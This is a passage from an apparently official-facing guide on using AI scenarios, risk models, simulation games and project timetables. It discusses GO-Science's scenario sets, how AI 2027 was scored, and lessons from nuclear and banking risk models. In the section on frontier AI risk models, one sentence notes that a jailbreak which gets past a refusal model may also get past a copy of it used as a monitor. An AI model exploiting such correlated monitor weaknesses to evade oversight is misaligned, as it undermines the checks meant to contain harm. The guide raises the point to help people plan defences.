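So events in 2025 combined parts of two scenarios, as GO-Science had warned the real future would. The list would have helped officials most before 2025, but GO-Science published it three months after DeepSeek's release.

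The 2026 edition has no list of turning points, and the first dated events in its stories fall in 2028. An official trying to tell in 2027 which scenario is unfolding will find no published signs to look for. GO-Science instead asks departments to work out what they would need to monitor.

### Scenarios without probabilities

GO-Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. It also says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the future could move from one to another.

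Readers who need a likelihood may count the scenarios. In 2023, two of the five had the top capability score, so a reader would get a 40% chance. In 2026 only one does, so the same method gives 20%. The figure fell because GO-Science merged two scenarios into one, not because it had become less worried about rapid progress. The 2026 edition also groups its scenarios into three rates of progress, so someone who counts those instead would get 33%.

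The 2026 edition also contains forecasts in words. One of its key findings is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating frontier AI towards 2030, but in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete. GO-Science therefore implies that Open Frontier is one of the less likely futures, but doesn't say how much less likely.

Departments can add their own forecasts by choosing which scenarios to use. In a case study in the 2026 edition, the Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption, reasoning that the important question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist.

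In the two scenarios the department left out, public attitudes deter some uses of AI in healthcare. Suppose the department planned to train fewer medical secretaries because AI would do the paperwork. The plan might succeed in all three remaining scenarios and fail in both of the omitted ones. If the department considered only the remaining three, keeping some training places open would look wasteful, which is how crowding out could begin. The case study does not mention any decision that changed in this way, and the department did ask clinicians, regulators and outside experts whether its scenarios were complete.

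### Scenarios without a British government

Neither edition includes any new policy from the UK government. Officials can therefore use a scenario as the no-new-policy half of a causal comparison, then add a policy and ask what would change. But the 2023 edition calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so officials who treat these futures as forecasts will expect too much harm.

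Readers who compare a new law with a scenario that assumes no new policy may credit the law with benefits that other measures would have brought. Suppose AI-assisted fraud would cost Britain £10 billion a year with no new policy, £6 billion with the measures already planned, and £5 billion if Parliament also passed a licensing law. The law would save £1 billion a year, but comparing it with the no-policy scenario would make it appear to save £5 billion.

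The 2023 edition recommended three "low regret" areas for action: reducing bias in models, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international cooperation. It chose them because they would help across the scenarios, but regret also depends on an action's downsides in each future. Cooperation turned out to have downsides. The 2026 edition reports that Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the joint principles of the 2025 global AI summit.

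### One baseline for every department

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the 2026 foreword that she wants the scenarios to be "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". There is a good case for this. If the health department expects AI to replace a fifth of its clerks while the Treasury counts on income tax from those clerks, their budgets will rest on contradictory assumptions.

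Departments that rely on the same scenarios risk all making the same mistake. Suppose each of ten departments has a 20% chance of overlooking an important development. If they plan separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If they all rely on one set of scenarios that has a 20% chance of missing it, the chance that all ten overlook it is one in five. On average two departments overlook it in either case, but when they plan separately, at least one almost always notices it and can warn the others. The real difference is smaller, because departments that plan separately still read the same news and consult many of the same experts.

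The 2026 edition contains a figure that could spread in this way. Its evidence section cites 2025 research that found the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But its introduction gives a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. At the seven-month rate, the length in February 2026 would have been about 39 minutes. METR's measurements are uncertain, but even the lowest value in its range for the February model, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling time of less than four months.

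A department that copied the seven-month figure into its plans would underestimate recent progress. If ten departments copied it, their plans would match, and each might take the match as confirmation that the figure was right. The government can keep the benefits of a common set of scenarios and still ask one team to test the plans against a scenario from outside that set.

### AI 2027, a single dated story

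*AI 2027* is an obvious scenario to check. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give their goal as "predictive accuracy", whereas GO-Science says its own scenarios are not predictions. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026 the company's AI speeds up its research on algorithms by 50%. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. In January 2027 a new model triples the speed of OpenBrain's research, and by the end of that year AI surpasses all humans at all tasks. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down.

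The date in the title of AI 2027 is easy to misread. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be several years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with smaller chances after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without the event.

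The authors were also unsure how fast the last stage would go, and thought it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. A change that takes one year in the story could therefore take from about two and a half months to five years. An official who remembers only the title would miss both qualifications.

Journalists passed on some of the uncertainty. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports Kokotajlo as saying that AI would be a superhuman coder by early 2027 if current trends held.

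There is little evidence that officials have read the AI 2027 scenario. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a commentary, says that the scenario's website has had nearly a million visits and that Vice President JD Vance reportedly read it. Even if he did, that would not show that it changed his confidence or any decision. This evidence does not establish that AI 2027 misled a government.

### How the authors changed their dates

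Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts both earlier and later. Their main milestone is now the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Early 2027 for a superhuman coder, if trends held. Lifland's own median was 2030 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s |
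| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |

The April 2026 change comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published by the authors' own organisation, AI Futures Project. Revising a forecast is good practice, since someone who follows the evidence should sometimes move the date later and sometimes earlier. But the milestone also changed, from the superhuman coder to the somewhat less demanding automated coder, so the dates are not strictly comparable.

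The assumptions behind the dates also changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) explains that earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of the authors had assumed no slowdown, although their supporting documents implied the opposite. The forecasts now describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. An official deciding whether to slow AI down can use such a forecast to estimate what would happen without a slowdown. Anyone who expects governments to slow AI down should expect later dates.

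### How people scored the story

AI 2027 is easier to check than the GO-Science set because it gives specific dates, but people still disagree about how accurate it was. It predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test on which the best score had been 72%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, noted that a model had reached 82% by 29 September and called the result remarkably close. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own forecast more harshly, counting the best score at the deadline, 74.5%, and calling progress surprisingly slow.

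Both judgements describe the same prediction. The later score of 82% was only three points below the predicted 85%, but by the mid-2025 deadline the score had risen by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. For an official who needs to know when something will happen, the result at the deadline matters more.

The overall score also depends on how the predictions are combined. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo reached their figure of 65% of the story's pace by averaging across categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central.

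In August they put the pace at 70–90%. By then they had removed some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test-score predictions that had gone badly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the shorter list rather than from faster progress.

The original scenario also included a graph with an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the authors' corrected model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph. Someone who planned around the graph in April 2025 would have expected faster progress than the authors' own model predicted.

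The clearest errors were social and political. The forecast about China's AI projects had failed, and the authors' biggest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they estimated the lead at no more than two months.

### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

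GO-Science offers several futures without probabilities, while AI 2027 offers one future, with probabilities published separately. Central banks have debated the same choice for longer. In a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, the economist Ben Bernanke criticised the Bank's probability charts as hard to interpret and recommended relying more on scenarios.

Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, that policymakers need both scenarios and forecast ranges. The Federal Reserve's staff already give its interest-rate committee both in one briefing book. The December 2018 book described a recession that began in the financial system, without saying how likely it was. It also gave a range of forecasts for economic growth, without saying what might cause the bad outcomes. Committee members could not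 find the probability of a financial recession in either part.

Their method, called Scenario Synthesis, connects the two in four steps:

1. Analysts describe the range of outcomes they would expect if each scenario's assumptions held.
2. They choose a forecast of the same outcome that does not assume any of the scenarios, such as a survey of forecasters.
3. They find the weights that make a mixture of the scenarios match that forecast as closely as possible.
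4. They examine any remaining gap, which may mean that a scenario is missing.

Suppose a ministry has three AI scenarios, and the chance of large-scale harm within two years is 1% in the mildest, 5% in the next and 8% in the worst. If a panel's overall forecast is 10%, no weighted average of the three can match it, because the highest is 8%. The ministry needs a more dangerous scenario or a reason to think the panel is wrong.

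If the chance of harm in the worst scenario is 40%, several sets of weights would match the panel's overall forecast of 10%, and the worst scenario's weight could be anywhere from 14% to 23%. If the forecast were 3%, that weight could be no more than about 5%. The weights therefore depend heavily on the forecast, but a single forecast isn't enough to determine them.

The economists met both problems when they applied the method to December 2007, just before the financial crisis. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who were in daily contact with Wall Street, put the chance that the economy would shrink in 2008 at roughly 15%. Respondents to a long-running survey of professional forecasters thought a bad year was much less likely. The two forecasts therefore implied sharply different weights for the same scenarios. One scenario described a credit crunch, but the set largely missed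 the range of severe outcomes that included the 2008–09 crisis. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, warns that a mixture of scenarios can badly understate the risks unless the set includes more extreme futures.

Adrian and colleagues give each scenario a weight, which is its share in a mixture, and the scenarios in a mixture may overlap. This partly answers an objection GO-Science could raise, that probabilities do not suit overlapping scenarios. However, Adrian and colleagues say that analysts can treat a weight as a probability only under certain conditions, so it is not automatically the chance that a scenario will come true.

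A stronger objection is that AI policy has no good forecast to match. Economists have collected probability forecasts of economic growth since 1968, and most of them still underestimated the danger in 2007. Forecasters have much less practice with AI disasters. The nearest equivalent of the New York staff may be evaluators such as METR's, who have worked inside an AI company, but companies can restrict what those evaluators publish.

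For now, the method seems more useful for finding missing futures than for producing exact probabilities. The official in the licensing example doesn't need precise weights for all five GO-Science scenarios. If only Take-Off would bring the disaster in the table, the official just needs to judge whether Take-Off is more than about 14% likely, the point above which the temporary halting power is better than doing nothing.

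### Questions to ask about a scenario set

An official can put these questions to the people who wrote a set, or to the colleagues who want to use it:

- Which combinations did you drop, and would any of them be worse for us than the ones you kept? The 2023 selection had no future with very capable, unsafe and heavily used AI.
- Has anything in your slowest future already been overtaken? AI agents passed the limits of AI Disappoints years before 2030.
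- What should we see in the next 12 months if this scenario is coming true? If the first dated event is in 2028, as in the 2026 edition, the department should write its own signs before it uses the set.
- Which scenarios have we stopped using, and would our plan fail in them? The health department set aside both futures with slow progress.
- Which policies does the scenario assume? If it assumes none, we should compare a new law with existing plans and not with the scenario.
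- Do the figures agree with each other? Someone should recalculate at least one trend, as the seven-month doubling time shows.
- Which team in government is using a different set? If there is none, nobody is well placed to notice a shared mistake.
- Is the headline date the most likely one or the median, and does it assume that governments do nothing? AI 2027's readers needed both answers.
- Who scored the earlier predictions, on what deadline, and which ones did they leave out? The pace of AI 2027 rose between two gradings after its authors shortened the list.
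- Could any weighting of these scenarios match the forecasts we trust? In 2007 the Federal Reserve's scenarios could not account for the worst outcomes.

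## Using risk models and simulators without overrating control

Officials can adjust a risk model or simulator, whereas they can only read a published scenario. When they enter a stricter rule, the projected losses fall. Being able to make such changes helps officials compare policies, but it may also lead them to expect more influence over events than a policy will give them, a bias known as the illusion of control.

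### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best-known of her six experiments. Office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people chose their own card, and the experimenter picked one for each of the other 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

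In another experiment, some people learned their lottery ticket's three numbers one at a time over several days, and others learned all three at once. The experimenter then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Longer involvement made people more likely to turn down a better option, and an official who has spent weeks adjusting a model could become attached in the same way to the policy its results support.

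Langer thought that choice, involvement, competition and familiarity make people mistake chance for skill. A policy simulation can have all four, since players pick a policy, work on it for hours, compete with colleagues and get to know the game.

Later research casts doubt on whether choice makes people think they are more likely to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The averages were 5.49 for those who picked and 5.45 for those who didn't. Langer's office workers may have asked for more money because they liked the player on their card or expected to regret selling a winner, not because they thought the ticket was more likely to win.

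In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of the 17 experiments, this time with 3,064 people. They told everyone that a prize was equally likely to be in any of three boxes. About 22% still gave the boxes unequal odds, whether they had chosen a box or received one at random, and 21% did so before anyone had a box. A minority had false beliefs about the odds, but choosing a box did not cause those beliefs.

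The evidence that early success misleads people is somewhat better. Langer and Jane Roth found in 1975 that people who won early in a game of pure chance overrated their ability to predict it. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication with a smaller effect than expected and one with mixed results. A team whose first two policies succeed in a simulation should therefore rerun them before concluding that it has found a good strategy.

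### When people underrate their control

Langer's experiments could reveal only overestimates of control, because people have no control over a lottery to underestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, studied situations in which people did have some control. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one of their tests, in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen and judged how much control they had. They overrated their control when the click worked 0% or 15% of the time, underrated it when the click worked 85% of the time, and judged it accurately when the click always worked.

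This result calls for caution because other researchers have questioned the data in some of Francesca Gino's papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint work, Don Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for this paper. He also reports that a new, direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies produced largely the same results.

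If people overestimate their control in some cases and underestimate it in others, telling officials that they have less control than they think could make some of their judgements worse. Suppose an official believes that a halting order would work 60% of the time for any developer. The true figure is 90% for an American company that runs its model on its own servers and 10% for a group that has already downloaded a model's weights. A general warning that lowers both estimates to 40% would reduce the official's error on the group from 50 points to 30, but increase the error on the company from 30 points to 50, so the official needs to know which developers the order can reach.

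### Planning with a what-if model

A few years after Langer's experiments, Hogarth and Makridakis (1981) reviewed the psychological research in *Forecasting and Planning* and listed the illusion of control among the errors likely to damage forecasts and plans. The others included overconfidence, collecting redundant information and failing to look for evidence against one's own view. They also cited many studies in which simple quantitative models predicted more accurately than people did.

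In an experiment on redundant information, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025, *Information Illusion*) asked 196 business students to forecast the prices of three stocks three months ahead. For one stock, the students saw only past prices and returns. For another they also saw figures from the company's accounts, and for the third they saw all of this plus details such as the number of employees. The more information the students received, the more they felt they had the relevant information, but their forecasts did not become more accurate. The extra information also made the less overconfident students lower their expectations of winning a prize, so it did not increase confidence in every respect.

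In two experiments published in 1994, Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann tested a what-if model, a tool that lets planners enter a trial plan, see the projected result, then revise the plan and try again. In the first experiment, the model gave its users no significant gain, yet almost all of them thought it had helped. The experiment may have missed a modest benefit, but the users' belief was poor evidence of one.

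In the second experiment, people could compare the what-if tool with a decision rule, a formula that works out the plan. They were indifferent between the two, even though following the rule would have saved a substantial amount of money. This is the more serious finding for an official, because the illusion kept people from preferring the cheaper method.

The feedback from a what-if tool may explain this. Suppose a planner's first draft has a projected cost of $1.5 million, and ten revisions bring it down to $1.2 million. The planner concludes that the tool saved $300,000. But a planner without the tool might also reach $1.2 million by thinking the problem over, and the rule might produce a plan that costs $1 million. The tool compares each draft only with the planner's earlier drafts, so the planner never sees either comparison, however many revisions they make.

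Clark and Wohl report that instructions encouraging people to think analytically reduced the illusion of control in experiments where they judged whether their actions caused an outcome. A tool's designers might encourage similar thinking by showing the rule's result beside every plan.

### The reactor safety study

Nuclear regulation shows what can happen when a government promotes a risk model's results. In the early 1970s the US government commissioned a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. The team broke possible accidents into chains of failures, such as a broken pipe followed by a failed pump, and estimated the probability of each chain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Its executive summary was partly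 in question-and-answer form, and one question was whether a nuclear plant can explode like an atom bomb.

People widely quoted the summary as evidence that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979). After the campaigning group Union of Concerned Scientists and others objected, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group published its findings in September 1978 as Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error.

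Multiplying probabilities makes this mistake easy. Suppose a plant has two safety systems, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both systems fail one time in 10,000. But if 10% of the first system's failures come from something that also disables the second, such as a fire in a room containing both systems' cables, both fail about one time in 900. The first estimate looks as precise as the second but is too low by a factor of 11.

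In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the NRC as adding that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Soon afterwards, on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis stressed that the study had understated its uncertainty, not necessarily the risk.

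*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the nuclear industry's research institute, argues that the estimates were probably too high and, if too low, were off by a factor of less than four. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is compatible with the review group's finding. An official could have used the study's central estimate of the danger and still gone wrong by trusting the narrow range around it.

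The NRC still gives risk models a major role in regulation, alongside engineers' judgement, and credits the 1975 study with contributing greatly to the methods it uses. The study had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed heavily to the danger. Both played a part in the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC disowned the summary.

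Critics continued to find errors in later models. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share an owner and a basic design. The original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times more likely than one at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the difference was a factor of two. The critics present this as proof that the numbers are unreliable, but it also supports the models' defenders, because the implausible gap was visible only in the numbers. It would have stayed hidden if the owner had simply described both plants as "very safe".

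In *Union of Concerned Scientists Report*, an NRC advisory committee replied that giving up risk assessment would be a disservice to the nation. It also acknowledged that the critics had worked from summaries because they could not see the full models, and it recommended better public access, which outsiders need in order to challenge a model's assumptions.

The NRC also changed how it distributed the 1975 study. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told staff to send out the summary or full study only with the critical review and the NRC's statement. A department could adopt the same rule for AI risk estimates, so that ministers receive the headline number together with the strongest criticism of it.

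### Value-at-risk before the 2008 crisis

Banks made a similar error with value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a bank will lose on all but its worst days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $50 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on 1% of trading days, or two or three days a year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, international rules let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses.

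The estimate depends heavily on the past data behind it. Suppose the $50 million figure comes from calm years, when the bank's daily results had a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of $21.5 million. If markets become twice as volatile and the results still follow a bell curve, the bank will lose more than $50 million on about 12% of trading days, or 31 days a year. VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses are on the worst days. One bank with a VaR of $50 million might lose $60 million on its worst day, while another with the same VaR might lose $2 billion.

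In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing market moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If market moves followed a bell curve, a bank should not expect a loss of even eight standard deviations once in the age of the universe. Wrong assumptions in the model were a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

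Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba argue in *Ending the Illusion of Control* (2009) that statistical models underestimate uncertainty because modellers often assume that events are independent, that errors will be manageable and that the spread of errors stays constant. The first and third assumptions failed in 2008, when American mortgage losses spread around the world and stock prices swung far more than in previous years. Human judgement alone is no safeguard, since people often underestimate uncertainty even more than models do.

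They recommend building reserves against recessions, because nobody can reliably predict when one will come. A larger reserve is a robust option for a bank, because it helps whatever causes the losses. A low VaR figure could discourage a bank from building one by making extra capital look wasteful. As a safety margin, the rules required capital of at least three times the VaR estimate, averaged over recent weeks. But a multiple of an estimate from calm years may still be too small for a crisis.

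### Risk models for frontier AI

Models of frontier AI risk can have all of these weaknesses. In the simple cyberattack model, 200 attempts a year, a 5% success rate and an average loss of $4 million per successful attack give an expected loss of $40 million a year. Suppose each input could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, a reasonable range for the annual loss is about $6 million to $268 million. If all three inputs are wrong in the same direction, the loss could be as low as $1.5 million or as high as $1.1 billion. The errors could well be correlated, because a more capable model might lead to more attempts, more successes and greater damage. A report that gives only the $40 million figure leaves out most of this uncertainty.

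Records of past attacks may understate current risk, just as a bank's data from calm years can understate its losses in a crisis. Attacks that took place before AI agents could work for hours on their own are weak evidence of how often attacks will succeed now. Safeguards can also fail for the same reason. If a developer uses one model to refuse dangerous requests and a copy of it to monitor the conversation, a trick that gets past the first may get past the second.

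Testing a policy in the model can give an official an illusion of control. Suppose the official enters a safeguard requirement that halves the success rate, and the projected annual loss falls from $40 million to $20 million. But the law might cover only 30% of attempts, because the other attackers use foreign models or weights they have already downloaded. Of the 200 attempts, 60 would then succeed 2.5% of the time and 140 would still succeed 5% of the time, resulting in 8.5 successful attacks and a loss of $34 million. The law would reduce losses by $6 million a year, less than a third of the projected $20 million reduction.

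Defenders of such models can fairly reply that the model made this mistake easy to find. An official who argues without a model that "stronger safeguards will reduce attacks" also makes an assumption about which attackers the law reaches, but a colleague may never notice it. In a model, the colleague can add the missing 30% and see what happens. Epstein made this argument for explicit models, and the comparison of the two Tennessee plants is an example.

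Hogarth and Makridakis recommend doing more sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes, and more often calculating what new information would be worth. If the safeguards cost $10 million a year, they are worth having only if the law covers more than half the attempts. The official can therefore stop refining the estimate of the average loss for now and find out which models attackers use. At 90% coverage, the law would save $18 million a year, so an official who dismissed it as futile would be underrating the government's influence.

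### AI policy simulation games

In a simulation game, people take the roles of governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and an umpire decides what happens after each move. Games seem well suited to exploring how people might react. The AI 2027 team's exercises may have improved its story, but they did not make its political forecasts reliable.

An umpire's rulings can build the conclusion into the game. Suppose ten teams play a game about a dangerous model, and eight of them stop it with a halting order. If the umpire rolled a die and let the order succeed 80% of the time, the result only reflects the designers' assumption. It may look like strong support for the order, but it provides no new evidence that the order would work in reality.

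Clark and Wohl describe a similar feature of some slot machines, a button that lets players stop the reels. The result is already fixed when the reels start to spin, yet many players who press the button and win feel that they caused the win. Players in a policy game do make real choices, so the comparison applies only to what the umpire has decided in advance.

Organisers can test this by running the game again with different rulings. Half the teams could play a version in which halting orders usually fail. If those teams still do better with the power to issue the orders than without it, the case for that power no longer depends on the original assumption. If they do worse, the organisers know the assumption matters and can ask lawyers and engineers whether it is true.

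Games can also help officials without predicting anything, as Dark Winter did when it exposed the lack of spare hospital capacity. If the person playing the commerce secretary orders a company to stop releasing a model and nobody in the room knows which law allows it, the game has revealed a possible gap, however unlikely the scenario is. Organisers should therefore keep two lists after a game, one of the gaps that players found, which staff can check, and one of the outcomes that the umpire decided, which nobody should quote as evidence that a policy works.

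### Comparing a tool with a simple rule

Since users' praise is a poor guide, a ministry should compare a tool with officials' unaided decisions and with a simple rule. Hogarth and Makridakis's evidence on simple models and Davis and Kottemann's second experiment both support including the rule. Makridakis and colleagues similarly want organisations that publish regular forecasts to report their past accuracy against simple benchmarks.

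Suppose the ministry prepares 40 cases of AI models awaiting release, each with the information an official would have had at the time. A separate team knows which eight are dangerous. One group of officials, chosen at random, decides unaided whether to halt each release, and the other uses the risk model. The rule is to halt the release of any model that passes a specified test of hacking skill. As in the licensing example, a dangerous model adds a loss of 40 units if halted and 100 if released, and a harmless one adds 10 if halted and nothing if released.

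| Method | Dangerous models halted (of 8) | Harmless models halted (of 32) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided officials | 5 | 8 | 580 |
| Officials with the risk model | 6 | 12 | 560 |
| Simple rule | 7 | 6 | 440 |
| Halt every release | 8 | 32 | 640 |

In this invented result, officials with the risk model did slightly better than unaided officials. But their 20-unit advantage is very weak evidence, because halting one more dangerous model saves 60 units and a single different decision could reverse the result. The rule did much better than either group. The ministry could adopt the rule, or use the risk model to look for cases in which the rule would fail.

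The test works only if the ministry takes some precautions. It should choose the rule before anyone sees the answers, since a rule fitted to these 40 cases will look better than it is. It should ask both groups how confident they are, because the main worry is a tool that raises confidence more than it improves decisions. The ministry will have to invent some cases, since nobody can observe the harm that a halted model would have done. A good score on invented cases may not carry over to real ones, so the ministry should repeat the comparison as it collects more real cases.

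A tool may also serve purposes other than better decisions. Hogarth and Makridakis point out that planning has many functions in an organisation, some of them unstated and in conflict with each other. If the ministry values a model because it exposes assumptions, it can test whether the model does so. Analysts could plant one false assumption in the model, such as that a law reaches every attacker, then give half the panels the working model and the other half a written summary of its results. If the panels with the model find the mistake no more often than the others, the model is not serving the purpose it was bought for.

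## Setting realistic timetables for AI policy

Officials can halve a projected loss by adding a new rule to a risk model, but someone still has to bring the rule into force. The timetable for that is also a forecast, and its dates are usually too early because of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

The table in the licensing example assumed that every policy takes effect immediately. Suppose that the models are dangerous, that the harm is equally likely in any of the next 24 months, and that a licensing office takes 12 months to open. The expected loss under licensing is then 65, not 30, because the government has no protection for half the period. If the office takes 19 months to open, the expected loss is about 85, and if it takes 24 months, the loss is 100, the same as doing nothing. With a halting power that starts after three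 months, the expected loss is 47.5. Licensing had a lower loss than the halting power in the dangerous future only because the table left out setup time.

### Why people underestimate their own projects

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) traced the planning fallacy to the kind of information people use. Planners usually take an internal approach, thinking through the parts of the project in front of them, and neglect the external approach of asking how long similar projects took.

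The internal approach produces dates that are too early for the same reason that a long scenario can seem too likely. A series of steps can be improbable as a whole even when each step is probable. If a licensing office depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is about 33%. Planners who add a safety margin rarely add enough, because they start from the original date and stay close to it.

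Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested these ideas on students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In the first study, 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses predicted when they would hand them in. They also predicted the date if everything went as well as possible, and the date if everything went as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Average days predicted | Share of students who finished by then |
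|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average. That average is too low because it leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later, so an official can use teams' estimates to judge which of two projects will probably take longer, even if both dates are too early.

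In a second study, students were 74% sure on average that they would finish an academic task by the date they gave, but only 37% did. In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 1% were about past problems. They also gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own past delays than for their friends'.

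The fourth study tested a remedy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students one or two weeks to finish a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students who recalled, before predicting, how late they had finished similar work were still too optimistic. Another group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that could happen. On average, this group predicted they would finish in 7.0 days and finished in 7.0 days.

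This remedy removed the bias but did not make the predictions more accurate. Students' predictions were off by an average of 1.9 days with it and 1.8 days without it, because some who received it now predicted dates that were too late. The change would still be useful to a government. If its projects finish late about as often as early, it can plan for delays across all of them, which it can't do if it expects none.

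### Why a worst-case plan may not help

Managers often try to correct optimism by asking a team what could go wrong. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested this with students who had an assignment due within three weeks. Each student wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for finishing it, then predicted when they would actually finish.

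Students who wrote a worst-case scenario said they would finish about 18 hours after the deadline if that scenario happened. They still expected to finish 1.4 days early, which was not clearly different from the other groups' predictions. No student in the experiment expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did. The realistic scenarios were much more like the best-case ones than the worst-case ones.

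In another experiment, students wrote both a best-case and a worst-case scenario. Their final predictions were about as optimistic as those of students who wrote no scenarios, and the order of the scenarios made no clear difference. Students took pessimistic scenarios into account only when they predicted how long someone else would take. The researchers concluded that people disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own work partly because they want to succeed.

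A ministry could ask a second team with no stake in the project to read the worst-case plan and set the date. But outsiders make mistakes too. In the last of Buehler and colleagues' studies, observers overestimated how long other people would take.

Team discussion may make timetables even less realistic. The Psychologist describes a 2005 study in which people who estimated times in a group thought more about their own skills and their teammates' ability, and gave more optimistic estimates. The researchers suggest combining individual forecasts instead.

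### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a way to make people use the external approach. A reference class is a set of past projects similar to the planned one. Kahneman and Tversky set out a five-step procedure. The invented example below applies it to a licensing office with a 12-month plan.

1. **Choose the class.** The official finds ten earlier projects to set up a regulatory office. The projects differ in size, so the official compares how many times longer than planned each one took.
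2. **List the results.** The ten projects took 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 times their planned length. The middle of the list is 1.55, so a 12-month plan needs about 19 months for an even chance of finishing. Eight of the ten took no more than twice as long as planned, so it needs 24 months for an 80% chance.
3. **Ask what is special about this project.** The team has already hired half its staff, and expects to take only 1.1 times as long as planned, or about 13 months.
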